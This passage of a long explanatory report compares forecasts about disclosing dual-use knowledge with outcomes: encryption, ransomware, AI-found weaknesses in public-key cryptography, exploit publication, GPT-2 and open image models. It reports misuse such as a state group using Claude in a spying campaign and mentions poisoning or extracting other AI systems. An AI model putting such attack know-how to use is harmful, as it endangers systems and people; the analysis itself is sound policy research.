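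At those growth rates, 500 cases would have grown to between 29,000 and 512,000 within ten years. Nobody kept a worldwide count, but since 2000 the US courts' annual wiretap reports have recorded how often police encountered encryption.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Police could not read the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 |
| 2013 | 3,576 | 41 | 9 |
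| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 |

In 2010, Freeh's forecast would have looked clearly overstated, because the courts had not yet reported any wiretap that encryption defeated. By 2019, encryption defeated about one in seven wiretaps. Freeh had set no deadline and had spoken of widespread use, which came only when phone makers and messaging companies turned encryption on by default. Even so, "devastate" was too strong a word for a period in which the number of wiretaps nearly tripled.

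The counts also understate the problem, because police have little reason to seek a wiretap on a service whose messages they know they can't read, and those cases never appear in the courts' reports. But wiretaps are only one source of evidence, and phones now hold location records, photographs and years of messages that didn't exist in 1997.

### "Going dark"

Apple and Google announced in September 2014 that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. The following month, FBI Director James Comey warned that murder cases could stall, suspects could walk free and abused children might never be found. The FBI called the problem "going dark". Comey was describing what could happen, and some cases of each kind probably have occurred, so assessing his warning requires knowing how many.

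The FBI's best-known figure came from its director, Christopher Wray, who said in January 2018 that the bureau had been unable to get into 7,775 devices in a year. That May the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and the bureau admitted it had counted some devices more than once. Officials had spent months citing to Congress and the public a figure that was probably four to eight times the true number.

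The FBI had also been wrong in 2016, when it told a court that only Apple could help it open the phone of a gunman from a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. An outside company opened it within weeks. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists and suppliers before going to court.

Murder statistics are a rough check on Comey's first example. American police solved about 64% of murders in 2014, just over half in 2022 and about 61% in 2024. Encryption spread throughout that decade, so the recovery suggests that something other than encryption, such as the surge in killings after 2020, caused most of the fall.

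The warning about children has better evidence. In December 2023, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on its Messenger app, so that even Meta can't read the messages. The US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material received 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a new way of grouping duplicates, but after adjusting for this, the clearing house still counted about 7 million fewer incidents. Nobody knows how many of the missing reports would have led police to an abused child.

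Comey's critics made a poor forecast of their own. In *Don't Panic*, published in February 2016, a group of security and policy specialists convened by Harvard's Berkman Center argued that companies were unlikely to adopt end-to-end encryption everywhere, because many of them earned money from their users' data. Two months later WhatsApp turned it on for a billion people. The group did better with its other main prediction, that police would find new sources of data. In 2020 European police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and made more than 6,500 arrests over the next three years.

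### Forecasts of harm from restriction

American software companies could not freely export strong encryption in the 1990s. The Computer Systems Policy Project, an industry group, estimated in 1996 that the controls could lead to losses of up to $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. The government loosened the rules in stages and lifted most of them in January 2000, so the forecast was never fully tested. But the controls were in force for most of the period, and the American software industry boomed during it. A National Research Council committee, which had no commercial stake, thought in 1996 that the losses were at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The industry's figure was probably much too high.

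In a broader forecast, a 1982 review by the National Academy of Sciences concluded that secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). The government never imposed secrecy on that scale, so the forecast remains untested.

Almost no one foresaw that the export rules would still weaken security long after they changed. To sell abroad, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and much of it stayed there. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using it.

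### Ransomware

Opponents of restriction often argued that criminals would gain little from encryption, since they were careless with it and could get foreign programs anyway. Both sides were thinking of criminals who wanted to hide their messages or records. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung, then at Columbia University and IBM, described how a malicious program could instead encrypt a victim's files with the attacker's public key, so that the victim would have to pay for the private one. An extortion program in 1989 had failed partly because specialists could work out the key by examining the program, but with public-key encryption the program never contains the key the victim needs.

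Young and Yung built and tested a ransomware prototype, and concluded that computers should control access to cryptographic tools more tightly. Few people took much notice. Ransomware became a large business only after 2013, once criminals could collect payment in bitcoin. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

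Ransomware is the most serious harm that forecasts about public cryptography underestimated. The FBI's warnings do not count as a forecast of it, because Freeh was concerned with hidden conversations, and a Clipper chip in every telephone would not have protected a hospital's files. Young and Yung showed that such attacks were possible, and later events proved them right, though they gave no date or scale.

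The marginal harm is harder to judge. No evidence links the gangs to the 1996 paper, and an attacker can do without public-key encryption by making a new key for each victim and deleting it from the victim's machine. Some gangs now skip encryption and only threaten to publish stolen data. Freely available cryptography made the crime easier and more reliable, but so did bitcoin and badly maintained computers. The same cryptography also protects nearly every payment and password on the internet, and those benefits are almost certainly far larger than the harm.

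### AI and code-breaking in December 2026

In September 2026, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-driven mathematics might break public-key encryption. On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that US agencies did not name the affected systems and said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was more alarmed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him advising people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve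 cryptography, the two main public-key methods, were both affected.

News then emerged that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that Google had paused too, and that the agency was considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see any significant findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

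In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years early, but did not mention a pause.

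The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had responded to the week's events a day earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because rivals could make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument is common among cryptographers. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort was bound to fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

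Past secrets of this kind got out, but some lasted long enough to matter. The British had a version of RSA about four years before the public one. IBM researchers found a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until around 1990. But the field was small then, and in 1982 Wallerstein put it at a few dozen researchers. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to code-breaking, the secret would get out before the companies finish moving even their own systems.

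The best test of Soghoian's forecast would be when someone else finds the same weaknesses. An independent discovery in February 2027 would support it, whereas one in 2030 would mean that secrecy had gained several useful years. If someone instead learned of the weaknesses from files stolen from an American laboratory, the officials who feared theft would have been right. Goldwasser's forecast, which concerns what defenders lose, would gain support if researchers later found a serious flaw in the post-quantum systems and could show that the pause had delayed its discovery.

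The reassurance that there is no immediate threat has no deadline, so anyone scoring it has to choose one. A fair rule might be to count it as wrong if anyone uses these weaknesses to break a key of ordinary size by the end of 2027. But a foreign intelligence agency could do that secretly, and the NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If no break is reported by the deadline, that would therefore be weaker evidence for the reassurance than it seems.

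The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which anyone measuring their lead will need. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding now, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents. When they released the finding, anyone could check it against the fingerprint and confirm that the companies had known it by the time they published the fingerprint.

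## Software flaws and attack tools: forecasts and outcomes

Software security has the best data of the five fields, because companies run sensors that record attempted attacks and public catalogues list hundreds of thousands of flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change that repairs it.

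Someone who finds a software flaw can tell everyone at once (full disclosure), tell the software's maker privately and publish after a delay for repairs (coordinated disclosure), or tell nobody, as spy agencies and criminals often do. After decades of argument, most security researchers favour coordinated disclosure, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025).

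Opponents of full disclosure predicted that it would enable attacks by people who could not have found the flaws themselves. Advocates predicted that publicity would force software makers to fix flaws faster, and a few added that attackers would gain nothing.

### SATAN

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked computers over a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that an industry newspaper compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Silicon Graphics fired Farmer over his plan to release it. Every flaw on SATAN's list was already public, but Brown pointed out that the information had been hard to find and collate, so in practice only dedicated administrators had it.

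Two days after SATAN's release, Christopher Klaus mocked the warnings in a message to other specialists, *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995). Klaus thought the program needed too much memory and too many extra packages to suit most intruders. Klaus was also promoting a rival scanner, and two days was too soon to judge the warnings. But Klaus usefully asked whether the CERT Coordination Center, the main US body collecting reports of break-ins, had seen a dramatic increase. The center received 2,340 incident reports in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3% in a year when the number of computers on the internet roughly doubled. Many victims never noticed or reported a break-in, but a wave of attacks on the scale of the warnings should have shown up in these figures.

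The hope that SATAN would lead administrators to fix their systems was not met either. In late 1996 Farmer used a similar program to survey about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers. Nearly two-thirds had serious weaknesses, although SATAN had been freely available for more than a year and a half. He also scanned several hundred randomly chosen sites, and about a third had serious weaknesses. Only three organisations contacted him to ask about the scans.

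### Attacks after disclosure

Attackers never use most published flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) counted 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 and found recorded attacks on 921 of them, or 3.7%. A forecast that attackers would use any given flaw would therefore usually have been wrong. Researchers have to compare published flaws with unpublished ones to find out whether publication itself adds to attacks.

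In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this question using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 flaws picked at random from a public catalogue. Some flaws were secret at first and became public during the study. Publishing a flaw was associated with 0.74 more attacks per computer per day, and patching an already public flaw was associated with 0.48 fewer.

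These averages are fragile, because attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. The figure of 0.74 averages eight comparisons between consecutive periods. The first three account for all of it, and the other five average about zero. When Arora and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a public flaw appeared to add another 0.17. Patching can increase attacks because attackers study the patch to learn what it repairs. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days after when one wasn't. The study is reasonable evidence that attackers learn from disclosure, but we can't determine from it how much difference this makes.

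A later study with far more data, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), analysed alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 clients of an American security company during 2006 and 2007. It compared 532 flaws posted on a public forum with 669 disclosed only through private channels. Attacks on the publicly posted flaws spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more companies, but their total volume was 3.6% lower.

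Ransbotham and Mitra also report that immediate disclosure raised the risk of a first attack on any given day by 49.7%. That number appears to be the raw coefficient from their statistical model, and the usual conversion (e^0.497 ≈ 1.64) gives an increase of about 64%.

In a fuller version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), the same two researchers found no effect on the total volume of attacks. The effect of full disclosure was larger when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy. They wrote in a post for LSE Business Review that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, which suggests that defenders responded faster. However, every company in the study was paying specialists to respond. A company without specialists would still have faced the earlier attacks but might not have been protected any sooner. The study also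 can't show how many attacks succeeded, because the detectors counted attempts.

Zero-day attacks exploit a flaw before its public disclosure, so researchers can compare attacks on the same flaw before and after disclosure. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the 18 had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

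That figure is the extreme case, and the chart behind it counts different malicious files rather than victims. Criminals can repackage one program as many files, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. Their study also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, and use of those might have grown too. Even a far smaller increase would show that most attackers had not known about these flaws or had not been able to use them.

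### Published exploit code

Publishing a working exploit helps attackers more than publishing a description does. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, produced with the security company Kenna, used data from nearly 500 organisations. When someone released exploit code before a patch was available, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations did not fix the flaw any sooner in these cases, and security companies were slower to produce rules for detecting the attacks.

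Cyentia also found that flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as flaws without it. This is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing, because researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which attackers would favour anyway. The 98-day figure could be similarly biased if people were more likely to publish early when attacks had already begun.

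*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found exploit code for 8,453 flaws on GitHub, the main site for sharing it, and found that the first exploit now appears there sooner after a flaw is published. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that in December 2025 attackers used public exploit code for a flaw called React2Shell against more than 50 organisations within hours. The commentary still supports publishing such code.

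The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much more slowly than the number published. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, reported that public exploit code increased significantly in 2025, but it could confirm attacks on only about 1% of vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026 it added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. However, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Some attacks on recent flaws will come to light later, so the gap between flaws published and flaws used may narrow. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) similarly found no increase in the number of flaws attackers exploited when large American firms used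 an AI model to find and disclose more than twice as many.

### Whether disclosure speeds repairs

Advocates of disclosure were right that publicity makes software companies fix flaws faster. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and two colleagues reported that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Setting a deadline for publication can also put pressure on companies. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The average repair time for flaws it reported fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, though makers may have become faster for other reasons.

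But a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this point in October 2001, after several worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) had spread through flaws that already had patches. Culp called the publication of exploit instructions "information anarchy" and argued that it gave worm writers blueprints but, judging by the worms' success, had not frightened administrators into patching. Microsoft had an obvious interest in less publicity for its flaws, and Culp gave no numbers or dates that could be checked against outcomes. Still, Cyentia's data support the claim about patching. The two findings are compatible because a software company will hurry to write a patch to protect its reputation, while its customers may have thousands of machines to update and other work to do.

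The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how coordinated disclosure can fail at this last step. David Litchfield, a British researcher, told Microsoft about a flaw in its database software and waited for the patch before publishing demonstration code. Six months after the patch came out, someone used his code as a template for Slammer, which infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Litchfield believed the worm's writer could have written it without his code. If he was right, publishing the code did little additional harm, but Slammer still made him question whether publishing such code was worthwhile.

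The claim that attackers gain nothing from disclosure is true only if they would find the same flaws anyway. In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits to estimate that outsiders would find only 5.7% of the flaws within a year, and that an exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and phones, which many researchers examine, and estimated that 15–20% had a second discoverer within a year. On either estimate, most flaws would remain unknown to other attackers for at least a year, so the claim is usually wrong for a newly discovered flaw. It was closer to the truth for SATAN, which checked only for flaws that had already been published.

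### Mirai

In September 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords. They used the resulting botnet, a network of hijacked devices, to flood websites with traffic, including the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs. On 30 September one of Mirai's creators posted its source code on a hacking forum, apparently so that having a copy would no longer be evidence of guilt. Krebs predicted that many new botnets would soon flood the internet with attacks.

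Krebs's forecast came true within a month. On 21 October someone other than Mirai's creators used a version of it to disrupt Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other sites for hours. In November another version cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, who studied Mirai's first months, found up to 600,000 infected devices at once and 33 separate groups of control servers.

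Part of this harm would have occurred without the release. Mirai's creators had already launched some of the largest attacks on record, and the code for a similar, older program had been public since 2015. But if Mirai's code had not been published, the program might have died out after its three creators pleaded guilty in 2017. Other criminals were still adapting the code in 2025. Investigators could recognise it in the attacks, so few releases have a clearer link to later harm.

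### The stolen NSA exploits

Unlike Mirai's author, the NSA did not choose to publish its attack tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of them and posted a set on 14 April 2017. The set included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency is thought to have warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch a month before the leak. After the leak, Microsoft accurately said that most of the exploits no longer worked on supported, up-to-date products, but it did not say how many computers were out of date.

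Four weeks later, WannaCry, a ransomware worm, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, which reviews British public spending, found that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps.

WannaCry also provides unusually good evidence of marginal harm. The security company Symantec found earlier versions from February to April 2017 that were almost identical but spread with stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue, and these had reached only a handful of organisations. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, already had the motive and the rest of the program, so the leaked exploit probably accounts for most of the difference in reach.

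NotPetya followed in June. Western governments said Russian military hackers had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The leak's share of the damage is harder to estimate, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network.

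These attacks count against the forecast that the NSA could keep such tools secret. They also show what can happen once a reliable exploit is public, however it got out. They shouldn't count as failures of a decision to publish, since nobody responsible for the exploits decided to publish them.

### Security-testing tools in criminal hands

NotPetya's password-stealing code was based on Mimikatz, a program that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy had released in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. Delpy says Microsoft had dismissed the problem. Intruders widely adopted the tool, and Microsoft added protections in later versions of Windows. The release therefore supports both sides' forecasts, but the protections arrived slowly and many organisations kept older versions of Windows for years.

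Security specialists use attack tools to test their clients' defences. In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer collected 129 freely available tools and searched malicious programs and published investigations for signs of their use. The users ranged from petty criminals to government hacking groups. They rarely adopted tools that were complicated to operate, even powerful ones. They also made little use of the free tools in one category, and Litvak attributed this to the good alternatives sold in underground markets.

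Litvak's map shows that the warnings about reuse were right, but not how many attacks would have failed without the tools. The same is true of Metasploit, which drew objections in 2003. It became a standard way for companies to test their networks, and criminals and governments have used it too. Nobody has convincingly estimated whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Litvak suggested that authors keep publishing but make their tools harder for novices to use, or build in distinctive traces that defenders can detect.

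Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, allows a partial comparison with tools released free. Its owner, Fortra, checks buyers, but criminals have long used pirated copies. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a group representing health organisations obtained a US court order to help them shut down servers running those copies. Fortra reported in 2025 that it was seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. Some attackers had switched to free alternatives, so the number of attacks probably fell by less. Fortra could take legal action because the copies were illegal, which would not be true of a tool that anyone may download.

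### Finished tools and installed patches

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's makers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. They also argue that publication most helps attackers who could use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A finished tool extends that group to people with much less skill.

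The disputed releases mostly fit this account, though "finished" has to be defined carefully. SATAN was a complete program and did little visible harm, but it only listed weaknesses, and an intruder still had to know how to exploit them. Mirai took over devices automatically. EternalBlue performed the hardest step of an attack, and WannaCry's developers could supply the rest.

Whether people have installed a patch matters more than whether one exists. Mirai's victims often had no easy way to secure their devices and little reason to notice the infection. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Cyentia found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Microsoft and Google software, but more than 900 days for SAP and Linux.

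Most recorded attacks seem to come after a patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could establish whether the patch or the exploitation came first for only 366, and the evidence of a patch was earlier for 307 of them (84%). The true share is probably lower, because many of their exploitation dates are when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

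Arora and colleagues' 2006 paper includes a simple model that shows how tools and patches interact. Suppose a criminal can attempt κ attacks on computers chosen at random. A share n of computers has the flaw, and a share θ of those has the patch. Each success brings in ρ, each attempt costs c, and a working exploit costs C₀ once. The attack is profitable only if

C₀ < κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c]

For example, a criminal might attack 10,000 computers, 20% of which run the vulnerable software, at almost no cost per attempt, and make $50 from each success. If half the owners of that software have installed the patch, 1,000 attacks succeed and bring in $50,000. If 95% have installed it, 100 succeed and bring in $5,000. A criminal who had to spend $20,000 on an exploit would profit only in the first case, but one who could use a free published exploit would profit in both. The model doesn't cover attackers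 like those behind NotPetya, who were not trying to make money.

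## The first open releases of AI models: forecasts and outcomes

No network of sensors records what people do with downloaded AI models, so there is less evidence here than for software flaws. But hosted services such as ChatGPT soon offered the same abilities as the disputed models, which helps us estimate how much of the harm came from publishing weights.

### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced the model on 14 February 2019, listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and admitted that it wasn't sure this was the right decision. In May it adopted staged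 release, releasing weaker versions first and watching for misuse before releasing stronger ones. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, made the most specific forecasts. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, and thought the most likely culprit was a foreign power escalating its disinformation. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months and roughly $100,000 to copy GPT-2.

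Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, offered the main reassurance in *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient urging the company to publish. Zhang argued that people would learn to distrust machine-written text as they had learned to distrust edited photographs. Zhang also thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly, and feared that secrecy might spread to the rest of the field.

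Howard's forecast about copying was accurate. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, and a colleague published their own full-size version, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

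Zhang was wrong about the samples. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

OpenAI meanwhile searched public forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people had discussed misusing GPT-2 but had shown little technical understanding. It attributed the discussion to media attention after OpenAI's announcement, and said it had declined by mid-May. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Searching public forums couldn't reveal all misuse, since governments and organised criminals don't plan there, and Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented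 with language models.

That autumn Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. After one year, people had demonstrated the ability OpenAI feared, but no one was known to have done harm with it.

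Seven years later the picture is different.

| OpenAI's fear in 2019 | After one year | By 2026, with any AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | No known campaign | More than 1,200 unreliable AI-written news sites by one count in May 2025 |
| Impersonation | No known case | Scammers pose as lawyers and officials |
| Abusive or faked posts | Demonstrations only | Common in influence campaigns, usually with small audiences |
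| Spam and phishing | Talk on forums | About half the spam in one large sample by April 2025 |

The spam estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University and Barracuda, an email security company, who ran a detector on messages that Barracuda's filters had caught. The scams are better documented. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

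Almost none of this involved GPT-2, and most of it followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had called a public interface for producing text in bulk "a substantial threat" because unskilled people could use it. Seven months later OpenAI itself introduced such a service when it began offering access to GPT-3 through an API, although it vetted the early customers. The 2019 warning was right about machine-written text but overstated the danger of publishing GPT-2, which was the decision OpenAI faced.

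The nine-month delay doesn't seem to have produced much of a defence. OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 were machine-written, then out of every 10,000 articles it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones. About five in six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew a later detector because it was too inaccurate.

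Zhang's fear for open research was partly right. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025, but other developers published the weights of many far more capable models.

### The 2018 predictions

Some of the people who planned GPT-2's release had already made broader forecasts. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed 19 ways in which people might misuse AI that existed or was plausible within five years. It said that these were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen, so a use that hasn't appeared doesn't strictly make the paper wrong. The list can still show which misuses informed people had in mind. The scores below are rough. "Partly" means either that the use has been limited or that armies have done what the paper suggested individuals might do.

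| Predicted use | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and trust-winning chatbots | Partly | Yes |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Research only | Yes |
| Automated hacking | No known case | Yes |
| Human-like bots overwhelming a website | No known case | No known case |
| Automating criminals' chores, such as ransom talks | No known case | Yes |
| Choosing victims by their ability to pay | No known case | Partly |
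| Poisoning or tricking other people's AI systems | Research only | Partly |
| Copying a hosted model by questioning it | Research only | Partly |
| Terrorists adapting commercial drones or vehicles | Partly | Partly |
| Self-aiming weapons for novices | No known case | No known case |
| One person attacking with many drones | No known case | Partly |
| Drone swarms | Partly | Partly |
| Killing from a great distance | Yes | Yes |
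| Automated surveillance of dissidents | Yes | Yes |
| Fake videos of political leaders | Yes | Yes |
| Personalised disinformation in swing districts | No known case | No clear case |
| Finding influential people to target | No known case | Partly |
| Flooding the public with false or useless information | No known case | Partly |
| Manipulating what platforms show people | Partly | Partly |

By 2023, the five-year mark, only three of the 19 predicted uses had clearly happened. Iran's leading nuclear scientist had been killed in 2020 with a remote-controlled machine gun that reportedly used AI to correct its aim, China was using automated surveillance widely, and a crude fake video had shown Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. By late 2026, seven had clearly happened and nine more had partly happened. Brundage and colleagues were therefore right about more uses than it appeared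 in 2023, but they expected many of them too early.

Most of the predicted harms that appeared late were digital. In 2024 fraudsters used faked colleagues on a video call to take about $25 million from the engineering company Arup. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, says that criminals and state-backed attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. The predictions about robots and drones were less accurate about individuals and terrorists, who would need hardware as well as software.

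Brundage and colleagues also quoted a firmer forecast from a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The first widely reported case that may have been such an attack came in March 2019, when someone apparently used AI to imitate an executive's voice and steal €220,000 from a British energy company. If that was the first, it came at least half a year after the 12 months had ended, but earlier attacks that used AI could easily have gone unrecognised.

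Few of the confirmed uses depended on open weights. The list also left out sexual images of real people, although face-swapped pornography had been in the news since December 2017.

### Stable Diffusion and sexual images

Stability AI, a British company, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. A month later, Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to White House officials that people were using it to make images of violently beaten Asian women and pornography, some of it depicting real people. She asked them to consider export controls. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, told *The Verge* that harmful images would be a very small percentage of total use.

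In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the best count of what followed. They searched two websites for image models altered to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 they checked by hand, 96% depicted women. The targets were mostly celebrities, but one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when another company released a better open model called Flux.

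These figures don't measure abuse directly. A download may lead to no images or to thousands, and some of the images would not be sexual. But many uploaders hinted at sexual use, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. The count excludes models shared privately.

Eshoo's warning about real people was right, but whether Mostaque's forecast was right depends on what one counts. Deepfake models were 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants in the study and 29% of the Flux ones, which is not "very small", but most people who use an image generator never download such a variant. The forecast could be true as a percentage and still give a poor idea of the harm, because a tiny share of an enormous number of images can harm a great many people.

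Neither of them gave numbers for images of child abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, began monitoring AI-made images in 2023. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,500. Still images then increased again, and the charity found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

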